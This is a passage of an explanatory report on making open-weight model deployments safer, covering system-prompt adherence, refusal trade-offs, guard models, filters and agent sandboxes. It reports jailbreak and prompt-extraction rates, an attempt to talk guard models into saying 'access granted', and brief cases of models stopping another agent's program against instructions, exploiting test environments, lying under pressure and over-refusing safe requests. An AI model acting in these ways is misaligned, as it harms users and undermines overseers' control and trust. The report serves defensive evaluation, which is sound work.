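| Obtain a password in the system message | 96.5% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| Obtain a password in the developer message | 100% | 94.6% | 94.7% |

The larger gpt-oss model comes close to o4-mini on several tests, but a user could extract its system prompt in about one attempt in six, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for o4-mini. The gpt-oss models were about as good as o4-mini at refusing harmful requests wrapped in known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, so refusing harmful requests and obeying the system message are partly separate skills. OpenAI concludes that a deployer of gpt-oss may be less able to stop a jailbreak with a system message than OpenAI is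 with o4-mini.

More recent models do better, with large differences between families. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested models on 499 scenarios in which a user's request conflicts with a system rule. On average, the 13 open-weight configurations followed the rule 78.6% of the time and the 19 closed ones 88.7%. On 99 of these scenarios, the researchers also compared a plain rule with a version that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule and ruled out workarounds such as encoding the answer.

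| Model | All conflicts | Plain rule | Strengthened rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 98.3% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.5% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 86.3% | 80.1% | 99.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 73.8% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 70.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 33.1% | 70.6% |

Gemma 4, a Google model that fits on a single large graphics card, beat Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 93.1%, so an open-weight model can evidently be trained to follow the hierarchy well. The gains from stronger wording are compatible with *IHEval*, because the paragraph added there described the ranking in general, while these additions defended a particular rule. *IHEval* also found that stricter wording of the main instruction helped. Compliance also varied with the kind of rule. Across all 32 configurations, models kept to limits on topic and stance 93.8% of the time but obeyed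 a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time, so a deployer who doesn't want the model to use a tool would do better not to connect it.

Models follow mild instructions much less often. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models given conflicting one-line instructions, such as two ways to capitalise the names in a data file. When the deployer's line came first in the system message and a different instruction followed, Qwen 3 models obeyed the deployer's line 6% to 17% of the time, Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%, and the two gpt-oss models 63% and 76%. These percentages exclude replies that followed neither instruction; including them lowers the figure for gpt-oss-120b to 51%. The Qwen 3 models tested had at most 14 billion parameters. A later request about capital letters also looks like an ordinary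 change of mind, so the results probably understate how well the same models keep to a firm prohibition.

Laddha and colleagues also found that, in tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model they tested followed a policy over a conflicting instruction less often when the policy was at the start of the system message than when the identical text was in a labelled user message. The chat templates may be partly responsible, because they put tool descriptions next to the system policy, and the drop did not appear in formatting tasks without tools. Qwen 3 and gpt-oss followed the policy more often when it came after the conflicting instruction instead of before it, but Qwen 3.5's template rejects any system message that isn't first.

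Larger models in a family don't always follow the system message more often. *How Language Models Choose Sides* found that the system message had more influence in larger Gemma 4 models, but *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026), which tested models that process images, found the reverse for Qwen3-VL. When the user's instructions conflicted with the system message, the 2-billion-parameter version followed the system message 19.1% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter version 8.4%. GPT-5.4 followed it 83.3% of the time.

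A model can fail to follow a long system prompt even when nothing conflicts with it. Mu and colleagues took the prompt of a real adventure game and added between one and twenty simple rules, each requiring certain text under a certain condition. Every model they tested, open and closed, followed a few rules reasonably well, but performance approached zero as the number grew. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, could handle more rules than GPT-4o before its performance collapsed. The real prompts they collected contained 5.1 rules on average, so a company that adds a rule after every complaint could fairly quickly reach the number at which models struggle.

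The company might not notice. Laddha and colleagues searched the replies for any sign that the model had seen two conflicting instructions, and found one in at most 2.92% of any model's replies. The rest followed one instruction without mentioning the other, so a deployer has to test whether the model follows each rule when a message conflicts with it.

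## How much system prompts add to safety

Suppose a deployer adds a system prompt instruction to refuse harmful requests, and the model then refuses more of them. The model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, in which case the instruction has almost no downside. Or it may be refusing more requests of every kind, including customers' reasonable questions.

A smoke alarm with a sensitivity dial has the same ambiguity. Turning the dial up makes the alarm detect more fires, but it also goes off more often for burnt toast. Detecting more fires without more false alarms requires a better sensor.

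### Measuring caution and accuracy separately

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used to study eyewitness memory, gives the dial and the sensor a number each. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied it to refusals. The hit rate, H, is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of safe requests that it refuses. Two formulas combine them:

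d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Discriminability, d′, measures how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A model that refuses both at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is. The response criterion, c, measures the model's overall tendency to refuse. It is 0 when the model answers unsafe requests as often as it refuses safe ones, positive when the model leans towards answering, and negative when it leans towards refusing. Lowering c increases refusals of both safe and unsafe requests.

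### The same requests under 72 prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models, ten of them open-weight, the same requests under 72 system prompts from eight families. Answer prompts tell the model to put helpfulness first, Refuse prompts tell it to put preventing harm first, and Clarify prompts tell it to ask a question when the user's intent is unclear. The other five families cover giving partial help within safe limits, relying on sufficient evidence, following the instruction hierarchy, distrusting instructions in outside text, and analyzing harmful text without acting on it.

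Each prompt family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. A vague Refuse prompt might be only "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit prompt specifies when the rule applies, and the most detailed level adds a fallback for doubtful cases.

The refusal analysis used requests from two public benchmarks. HarmBench supplied 400 harmful requests. XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, supplied 250 safe requests that sound dangerous, similar to Mistral's question about killing a Linux process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The false-alarm rates therefore describe requests that are easy to misjudge, and would be far lower for ordinary requests such as a customer's question about delivery times.

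The choice of prompt family changed c much more than d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured the effects with partial η², the share of variation a factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain. For prompt family, it was .286 for c and .080 for d′. All 13 models were more willing to refuse under Refuse prompts (mean c = .302) than under Answer prompts (mean c = .553).

The effect on d′ was less consistent and varied in direction between models. Average d′ was 2.46 with Answer prompts, 2.28 with Clarify prompts and 2.25 with Evidence prompts. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, which counts only outright refusals as hits. If a model responds to a dangerous request by asking what the information is for, that counts as a failure to refuse.

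### What the numbers mean for a deployer

Refusal rates can also be calculated from d′ and c, since z(H) is d′/2 − c and z(FA) is −d′/2 − c. Under an Answer prompt, where c is 0.553, a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, has a z(H) of 1.2 − 0.553, or 0.647, which means it refuses about 74% of unsafe requests. Its z(FA) is −1.2 − 0.553, or −1.753, so it refuses about 4% of safe ones.

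| Case | d′ | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer prompt | 2.4 | .553 | 74% | 4% |
| Refuse prompt | 2.4 | .302 | 82% | 7% |
| More discriminating model, same c as the Answer prompt | 3.4 | .553 | 87% | 1% |

Suppose the cleaning-supplies company from earlier receives 520 alarming-sounding messages a month, of which 20 are unsafe and 500 come from worried customers. With the Answer prompt, its assistant answers about five of the unsafe messages and turns away 20 customers. With the Refuse prompt, it answers about four of the unsafe messages and turns away 33 customers. Before rounding, the Refuse prompt prevents 1.5 harmful answers but causes 13 more false refusals, so it is worth using only if the company considers one harmful answer worse than about nine false refusals. With the more discriminating model, the assistant would answer two or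 three of the unsafe messages and turn away only six customers.

More detailed prompts also made models more cautious without reliably making them more accurate. Average c fell from .506 for vague prompts to .435 for explicit ones and .363 for explicit ones with a fallback. Average d′ for the same three types was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, differences too small to distinguish from chance. On those averages, switching from vague prompts to explicit ones with a fallback would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 75% to 80% and false refusals from just under 5% to just under 6%.

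Models may refuse more because the prompt mentions refusing, rather than because it is clearer. None of the 24 vague prompts contains the word "refuse", while the most detailed versions in seven of the eight families include an instruction to refuse or decline something. Even the detailed Answer prompts do this. A deployer who adds a list of things to decline might therefore see the same shift.

### The choice of model

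The choice of model had a much larger effect than the choice of prompt, even on how willing the assistant was to refuse. Partial η² for model identity was .914 for sensitivity (d′) and .942 for willingness to refuse (c).

All ten open-weight models received the same 850 requests, so their scores are comparable. The last column below uses the study's formulas to estimate how many unsafe requests each model would refuse if a deployer could adjust the model's caution until it refused 5% of safe requests.

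| Open-weight model | d′ | Unsafe requests refused at 5% false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.02 | 92% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.94 | 90% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2.82 | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.35 | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.29 | 74% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 2.11 | 68% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 1.82 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.79 | 56% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 1.18 | 32% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.98 | 25% |

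Replacing Llama 3.1 8B with the only slightly larger Gemma 4 12B added about 1.0 to d′, about five times the difference between Answer and Evidence prompts. Newer models generally did better, and size mattered less. Nemotron, with 4 billion parameters, came close to Llama 3.3, with 70 billion.

The two lowest scores belong to models that DeepSeek made by training other companies' models on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. Llama 3.3 70B has more than twice the d′ of the distilled Llama of the same size. This gap fits the earlier evidence that further training can unintentionally weaken safety. It may also be partly an artefact, because Gupta and Tanwisuth limited the open-weight models' replies to 512 tokens. The DeepSeek models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some may have reached the limit before they could refuse.

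These results suggest that discriminability comes mainly from the weights, while a deployer can adjust the criterion with a sentence in the system prompt. A deployer can get more discriminability by choosing a better model. The right criterion depends on the product, and is lower for the homework app than for the poison-control line. A system prompt can therefore be valuable even if it doesn't improve the model's accuracy.

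### How far to trust the study

Llama 3.1 8B judged all the replies, without seeing the requests or the system prompts. One person labelled 105 of the replies and agreed with the judge on 68.6% of them (Cohen's κ = .564, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance). The judge did better on the distinction that d′ and c depend on, matching 18 of the 21 replies that the person called refusals. Of the 27 replies that the person called safe help, the judge matched only 5 and labelled 6 as refusals. All 105 replies came from the closed models, so nobody checked the judge's labels for the open-weight ones. The exact values of d′ are therefore uncertain, but random mistakes by the judge would be unlikely to shift all 13 models in the same direction.

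The closed models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each in this analysis, too few to rank their d′ values (3.14, 2.88 and 4.08) against those of the open-weight models. The main result holds without them. Among the ten open-weight models, partial η² for prompt family was .360 for c and .063 for d′, a wider gap than with all the models included.

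The main tests compare system prompts with each other and leave out the case with no system prompt. The effect sizes therefore measure the benefit of choosing one prompt over another, and adding a system prompt where there was none could have a larger or smaller effect. The prompts were also much simpler than those in real products, which combine many rules with conversation history and retrieved documents. The study did not test models on tasks that involve using tools.

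Models can also handle a risky request by asking a question or offering a safe alternative, and prompts affected how often they did so. Across all the study's items, including 2,520 from *IHEval*, Clarify prompts raised the share of replies that asked a question from 32.3% to 47.4%. Refuse prompts raised refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%. Safe Help prompts raised the share that offered a safe alternative from 2.8% to 6.8%, though the judge was poor at recognising these replies. For the cleaning company, asking a customer which two products they have already mixed may be better than either answering or refusing, but d′ does not count this as an improvement.

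### xAI's policy prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has described much larger gains from a system prompt. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company put a short refusal policy in the prompt. It tells the model to decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm, such as through violent crime, fraud or hacking. xAI found that the policy "greatly reduces" the rate of harmful answers, and that adding a warning about jailbreaks protected the model against common ones.

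xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for a coding model. xAI inserts a fixed safety prompt before every conversation and appends the customer's own system message to it. It also trained the model with this text in place, using examples in which the safety policy outranks everything else. xAI found that the fixed text made the model less likely to invent policies that didn't exist, and reduced the amount of safety training it needed.

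xAI tested refusals with thousands of harmful requests in six languages and had another model grade the replies. It also used AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks for models that act through tools. The table includes three later models, with Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 in their reasoning modes.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Same, with a jailbreak from the user | Harmful agent tasks (AgentHarm) |
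|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | 7% | 2% | 14% |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 0% | 1% | 30% |

The figures for Grok 4 and Grok Code Fast 1 are rates with the safeguards in place. xAI didn't publish the corresponding rates without the policy prompt, so readers can't verify the size of the improvement. For Grok Code Fast 1, it inserted the prompt in every evaluation. Both models also had safety training, so a rate of 0% doesn't show how much the prompt contributed.

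The two cards also give no false-refusal rate. xAI reports that reasoning about the policy made both models more precise, refusing only requests with clear harmful intent. That would mean a higher d′, which Gupta and Tanwisuth mostly did not find. But calculating d′ requires both H and FA, and xAI published only the equivalent of H. A model that refused every request would also answer 0% of the harmful ones.

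xAI did publish one comparison with and without an instruction, in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), though it concerns honesty. The test, MASK, first pressures a model to lie and then checks whether its answer contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief. xAI added a few sentences telling the model to answer truthfully and not mislead the user. With reasoning on, the rate of dishonest answers fell from 47% to 21%. With reasoning off, it fell from 63% to 54%. The same text removed more than half of the dishonest answers in one mode and about a seventh in the other, so the benefit of a prompt can depend heavily on whether the model reasons before it replies.

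### From the prompt into the weights

Grok 4.1 answered more plain harmful requests than its predecessors did. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports rates of 7% with reasoning and 5% without. By the following spring, xAI was training the refusal policy itself into the model. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on examples that reason about the policy, followed by reinforcement learning on both harmful and harmless requests. It lists refusal training and input filters as safeguards but no policy prompt. Grok 4.20 again answered almost none of the harmful chat requests, so a company can evidently get the answer rate close to zero with the policy in the weights.

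Grok 4.20 did worse on agent tasks. It went along with 30% of the AgentHarm tasks, about twice the rate of Grok 4. On AgentDojo, which tests whether malicious text can hijack a model as it uses tools, attacks succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. These figures show that a model's refusals in chat are a poor guide to its behaviour as an agent, but not that removing a prompt caused the decline, because much else changed between the two models.

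Following system prompts more closely also made Grok 4.20 more likely to cooperate with misuse when the prompt encouraged it. In xAI's automated audit, it cooperated in 18% of agent scenarios without that encouragement and 32% with it, while Grok 4's rate was 16% in both conditions. xAI calls the increase a side effect of improved instruction following. An open-weight model that followed system prompts as closely would have the same weakness, and whoever runs it could exploit that weakness because they write the system prompt.

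xAI has published the weights of some older models, but apparently not with a policy prompt. The file list for xAI's *grok-1*, released in 2024, includes no separate prompt file. In August 2025 the company released Grok 2, as The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported. The page for xAI's *Grok 2* explains how to start a server and send a message, and its example has no system message. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how much developers disclose, likewise found only usage information there. Musk promised the weights of Grok 3 within about six months and, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026), repeated the commitment in February 2026, but there is no sign of a release since.

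xAI's most favourable results for prompts therefore come from models that it runs itself. If it published the weights of Grok Code Fast 1, an outside deployer would receive a model that had learned to expect a particular safety text at the start of every conversation. Without that text, the model could be noticeably less safe than its card suggests, and the published results would give no indication by how much. xAI posts the system prompts for its consumer products online, so a deployer might be able to copy something similar, but would still have to test it.

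### A different prompt for each message

In *Sysformer*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to adjust the system prompt for every message while leaving the language model's weights unchanged.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Sysformer compares the embeddings of an ordinary system prompt with those of the user's message, then alters the system prompt's embeddings. The model then processes the altered prompt followed by the original message. The altered embeddings need not correspond to any words, so nobody can read them as an instruction.

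Sharma and colleagues trained the network on labelled requests. They rewarded it for making the model answer harmful requests with a fixed apology and comply with safe ones. Some versions of the training also penalised large changes to the prompt, to preserve what the deployer had written.

They tested five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of paired harmful and safe requests. They used the opening of Meta's 2023 safety prompt for Llama 2 as the ordinary prompt for comparison. The last column shows the result of applying the signal detection formulas to their refusal rates, with the same correction for rates of 0% and 100% that Gupta and Tanwisuth used.

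| Model | Harmful refused: fixed prompt → Sysformer | Safe refused: fixed prompt → Sysformer | d′: fixed prompt → Sysformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 33% → 93% | 7% → 17% | 1.0 → 2.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 90% | 70% → 7% | 1.6 → 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% → 97% | 30% → 3% | 2.6 → 3.3 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 10% → 90% | 3% → 20% | 0.5 → 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 83% → 100% | 13% → 10% | 2.0 → 3.4 |

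Discriminability rose for every model. The test had only about 30 harmful and 30 safe requests, so the individual values are rough, but most of the increases are far larger than the differences between Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompt families. Sysformer made Zephyr and Phi, which had rarely refused anything, much more cautious, but it made the two Llama models less cautious.

Sysformer's gain came from letting the prompt depend on the message. Sharma and colleagues also trained a single set of embeddings to use with every message, and it did little better than the ordinary prompt. With Llama 3.1, the refusal rates didn't change. In effect, Sysformer had learned from labelled examples which requests were harmful and signalled this to the model. That makes it closer to a filter than to a paragraph of instructions, even though it works through the system prompt.

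The system handled unfamiliar attacks poorly. When the team rewrote the harmful requests using 16 jailbreak methods, refusal rates were about the same as with the ordinary prompts. Training on six of the methods helped a good deal, including against methods left out of training. But in a wider test of 28 attacks, 22 of them absent from training, average refusal rates for four models still ranged from 48% to 73%. Sharma and colleagues also warn that users might learn to exploit the system, because their messages now influence the system prompt.

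This method requires access to the model's internals, so it suits open-weight models. A customer who can only send text to a closed model can't insert altered embeddings. The method also requires labelled data and someone who can train a network, so it isn't a substitute for a system prompt, which a small company can write quickly.

### Why the findings differ

Gupta and Tanwisuth limited how much the models they tested could reason about the prompt. They switched off Qwen 3.6's reasoning mode, ran the closed models at low effort, and cut off the open-weight models' replies at 512 tokens. xAI attributes much of its improvement to models that reasoned explicitly about the policy, and the honesty results for Grok 4 Fast support that explanation. A written policy may therefore help more than the signal detection results imply if the deployed model reasons before replying. Nobody has yet shown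 this for refusals by measuring both error rates.

The prompts also differed in how specific they were. xAI's policy names prohibited activities, while Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts mostly refer to harm in general, which refusal training presumably already covers. More specific instructions could help where that training has left gaps. The open-weight models in Bugaud's study, for example, helped with most surveillance requests when they had no system prompt. A deployer could add a sentence ruling out covert monitoring of employees. General benchmarks may not cover a company's own rules. If the cleaning company forbids advice on treating burns, HarmBench and XSTest will not show whether the rule works.

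Results also depend on the difficulty of the requests. xAI's test requests show clear criminal intent, which a capable model can easily recognise. XSTest includes safe requests chosen because they resemble dangerous ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that their d′ values changed when they used a smaller set of requests, although prompt family still affected c more than d′. A 0% harmful-answer rate on one set therefore doesn't contradict a d′ of 2.4 on another.

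A comparison that omits false refusals can rank two prompts in the wrong order. In Sharma and colleagues' test, Llama 2 refused all the harmful requests with the fixed prompt and 90% with Sysformer, but the fixed prompt also made the model refuse 70% of the safe requests.

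## Filters, tool permissions and monitoring around the model

A deployer who doesn't want to depend on the model's judgement can put other software around it. A filter checks inputs or outputs and can block them regardless of what the model would have done, and a permission system controls which of the model's requested actions are carried out. Unlike a system prompt, these checks still apply when the model ignores its instructions.

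### How a guard model runs

Many filters use a guard model, a classifier separate from the assistant. Suppose the cleaning-supplies company forbids help with making toxic gas but allows safety advice. The company's software sends each customer message to the guard before it reaches the assistant. The guard returns a label, such as "unsafe", often with a category of harm. The software might then block the message and show a fixed apology, pass the conversation to a member of staff, or display a poisons helpline number. The guard only supplies the label, so it gives no protection unless the company also writes code to act on it.

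Some guards return a score, and the deployer chooses the threshold above which to block messages. If a guard instead outputs its label as a word, software can often use the probability the guard assigned to "unsafe" as the score. A lower threshold catches more unsafe messages but also blocks more safe ones, which is the same trade-off as lowering c for a model's refusals.

Even a good guard can block more harmless messages than unsafe ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a small guard that missed 9.5% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe ones across seven public benchmarks. Suppose the cleaning company receives 10,000 messages a month, of which 20 are unsafe. At those rates, the guard would block 18 unsafe messages and 429 harmless ones, so only 4% of the blocked messages would be unsafe.

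The company would probably do better than that, because benchmarks contain many safe prompts that look dangerous and most customers ask about things like deliveries. If the guard wrongly flagged ordinary messages a tenth as often, it would block 43 of them, and about 30% of the blocked messages would be unsafe. The company can find its own rate by running the guard for a few weeks without blocking anything and reading what it flags.

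### Checking the request, the reply or both

An input check is quick and avoids spending compute on an answer that nobody will see. But it examines only the request, and a harmless-looking question can produce a harmful answer. An output check examines the model's answer, so it can catch a reply to a cleverly worded request that the input check missed.

Output checks are harder to fit into a chat product because users expect to see the reply as the model writes it. The deployer can hold the whole reply until the guard has checked it, which makes the product feel slow. Or it can show the reply immediately and withdraw it if the guard flags it, but the user may already have read or copied it. The deployer can also check the text as it appears. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard does this token by token.

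Guards also take time and computing power. The computation needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a guard with 0.8 billion parameters adds only about 1% to the computation a 70-billion-parameter model needs to read a message. A guard that writes out its reasoning before it decides takes far more time and computation.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company limits this overhead in its own services. Small, fast classifiers first pick out messages about subjects such as biology or self-harm, and a slower reasoning model reviews only those. In some cases the slower review runs in the background while the user receives the reply, and the company can step in afterwards. Safety reasoning still took up to 16% of all computing in some launches before October 2025.

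The slow second stage can only catch unsafe messages that the quick first stage flags. If the small classifier flags 95% of unsafe messages and the reasoning model recognises 95% of those, the pair catches about 90%. OpenAI therefore sets the first stage to err on the side of flagging.

### Guard models with open weights

A deployer can download a guard just as they download the model it protects. The table draws on the comparison in *HaloGuard 1.0* and on OpenAI's description of its own guard.

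| Guard | What it checks | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | Prompts and replies | A list of risk categories |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Prompts and replies | Predefined safety categories |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Prompts and replies, in one version while the model is writing | Categories, with the labels safe, controversial and unsafe |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (Astroware AI) | Prompts only | 46 written policies divided into 2,940 subcategories |
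| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Prompts, replies and whole conversations | Whatever the deployer writes |

Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", is useful because deployers disagree about doubtful cases. A homework app could block all content with that label, while a poison-control line could allow it.

Guards easily learn to react to alarming words instead of harmful intent. To try to prevent this, Astroware AI generated training data for each harmful subcategory by pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones that shared their subject and vocabulary but had a different purpose. For example, a harmful prompt might ask which cleaning products to mix to gas a flatmate, while its harmless match might ask which ones to keep apart for safety.

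The 0.8-billion-parameter version of HaloGuard, an open guard model that checks prompts, had an average F1 score of 90.9 on the seven benchmarks. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect. The score was higher than every other open guard's in the comparison, including some with up to 27 billion parameters. A version with 4 billion parameters scored 92.0 and wrongly flagged 3.5% of safe prompts. The developer ran these tests itself and, after reviewing the remaining errors, attributed most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks. HaloGuard does not yet check outputs, so a deployer would need a second guard for replies.

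OpenAI's guard takes a written policy along with the text and returns a decision with its reasoning. The deployer can change the policy without retraining the guard, and can read the reasoning to see why it blocked something. The cleaning company could add its ban on advice about treating burns, which a general list of risks is unlikely to include.

This flexibility reduces accuracy somewhat. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard on the subject it was trained for. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model had to apply several policies at once and was counted as correct only if it got every one right. The larger version was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 32.5% for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and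 52.2% for OpenAI's internal tool. On two public sets of moderation examples, the two versions' F1 scores were within a point of each other, so most deployers could probably use the smaller one.

A guard is usually a language model too, so an attacker might include a line in a message telling the guard to label it as safe. OpenAI tested whether a user could make its guards say "access granted" against the system message's instructions. The larger guard resisted in 72.8% of attempts and the smaller in 51.2%, both worse than the models OpenAI had built them from. The test used the guards as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker could change a label. A deployer should still test a guard with messages that tell it to label them as safe.

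### How the errors of two layers combine

Suppose the model refuses 80% of unsafe requests and a filter catches 90% of the rest. Of 100 unsafe requests, 20 get past the model and 2 get past both. In general:

share past both layers = share past the model × share of those that the filter misses

A filter's published detection rate doesn't provide the second number, because it covers all unsafe requests, including obvious ones that the model would have refused anyway. Suppose a filter catches all 80 requests the model refuses but only 10 of the 20 it answers. The filter's overall detection rate is still 90%, but 10 requests in 100 now get through, five times as many as before. That is the worst case for these two rates, because a filter that misses 10 requests can't let through more than 10. In the best case, the model refuses everything the filter misses, and nothing gets through.

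The model's false refusals also combine with the filter's. If the model refuses 4% of safe requests and the filter independently blocks 2%, the system refuses 5.9% of safe requests (1 − 0.96 × 0.98). The rate reaches its maximum of 6% if the two never refuse the same request, and falls to 4% if the filter blocks only requests that the model would have refused anyway.

At these assumed rates, the model alone would answer four of the cleaning company's 20 unsafe messages a month and turn away 20 of its 500 worried customers. Adding the filter would cut harmful answers to between 0.4 and 2 and raise the number of customers turned away to about 30. That is roughly three to five extra false refusals for each harmful answer prevented, compared with about nine for the switch to a Refuse prompt in the earlier example.

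Deployers gain most from a filter that fails on different requests than the model does. They can check this by collecting unsafe requests that the model answers and running the filter on only those.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filter

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes R1's weights and also offers the model as a hosted service. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports safety results with and without the service's "risk control system", which doesn't come with the weights.

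After each exchange, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and the reply to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with a policy of eleven standards. V3 analyses the reply and lists any standards it breaks, and the service then decides whether to withdraw the exchange. V3 therefore doesn't review harmful requests that contain none of the keywords.

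DeepSeek wrote 20 questions on each of 28 sensitive subjects in both Chinese and English, 1,120 in total. GPT-4o graded each reply as unsafe, as a rejection, or as safe, meaning a relevant answer with suitable cautions. Its grades matched human grades on more than 95% of a sample. For a second test, DeepSeek combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. It also ran both tests on V3. The last column below is what remains after subtracting unsafe replies and rejections.

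| Model and test | Unsafe replies: alone → with filter | Rejections: alone → with filter | Safe answers: alone → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, plain questions | 25.2% → 8.5% | 5.6% → 27.3% | 69.2% → 64.2% |
| R1, jailbreaks | 85.9% → 4.3% | 1.9% → 87.3% | 12.2% → 8.4% |
| V3, plain questions | 17.6% → 5.3% | 8.1% → 25.4% | 74.3% → 69.3% |
| V3, jailbreaks | 36.4% → 2.3% | 8.9% → 46.5% | 54.7% → 51.2% |

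On plain questions, the filter removed about two-thirds of R1's unsafe replies. Rejections rose by 21.7 percentage points, while unsafe replies fell by 16.7 points and safe answers by 5.0, so most of the new rejections replaced replies that DeepSeek wanted to stop. The filter also removed about 7% of the safe answers, though that share would presumably be much smaller for everyday questions.

These results also give a measured value for the second number in the formula. The filter missed about 34% of the unsafe replies that R1 gave to plain questions, but only 5% of those it gave under jailbreaks, where R1 itself did worst. Jailbreak templates may contain more of the keywords, and V3's first of eleven standards is to look for signs of manipulation, which could explain the difference. The templates were fixed in advance, so DeepSeek didn't test the filter against an attacker who could see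 which replies disappeared and adjust the wording.

The V3 results are useful for a deployer that can run only one model, because V3 was checking its own replies. The filter removed 70% of its unsafe replies to plain questions and 94% under jailbreaks. The same weights can evidently detect unsafe replies that they produced, at least when the software presents checking as a separate task with a written policy.

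Without a filter, a downloaded copy of R1 would have given unsafe replies to 85.9% of the jailbroken questions. DeepSeek recommends that deployers build a similar system, and its paper includes the full review prompt, though not the keyword list. Deployers need to edit the prompt before using it, because its standards also cover profanity, compliance with local policies, and predictions of earthquakes or stock market crashes, which may have little to do with what another company wants to prevent.

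### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by searching files, sending email or running code. The model writes the name of a tool and the details of the action, and the deployer's software carries out the request and returns the result. The software can therefore block a request regardless of what led the model to make it.

The most reliable restriction is still to leave a tool out, since models often use tools that their written instructions forbid. If the agent needs the tool, the deployer can limit what the tool can do. The cleaning company's assistant could look up only the logged-in customer's orders and issue refunds of no more than £20, with both limits enforced in code instead of the prompt. The refund limit holds whether a customer has tricked the assistant, a malicious web page has hijacked it, or it has misread the order.

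Permissions can't prevent misuse of what they allow, and some are dangerous in combination. An assistant that can read customer records and send email to any address can leak the records, although each permission may have seemed reasonable on its own.

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do when it runs code. It is an isolated environment, often a virtual machine, with a fixed share of memory, network access only to approved addresses, and its own copies of files, so the originals survive if the agent deletes everything. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes a test in which Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, gave DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash a long task and told it not to interfere with another agent's program. The model stopped the program to free up memory. Running the two agents in separate sandboxes would have prevented this.

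Sandboxes can have flaws, and capable models sometimes look for them. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, showed some tendency in tests to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the task. A sandbox also can't contain actions meant to affect the outside world, such as sending an email or paying an invoice.

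The deployer can require a person's approval for those actions. This works best when limited to the few steps that nobody can reverse, because an employee who has approved two hundred harmless steps in a morning will probably approve the next one without reading it. The approval screen should also show the actual recipient and amount, because the agent's summary of the action may be wrong.

### Logs and repeated attempts

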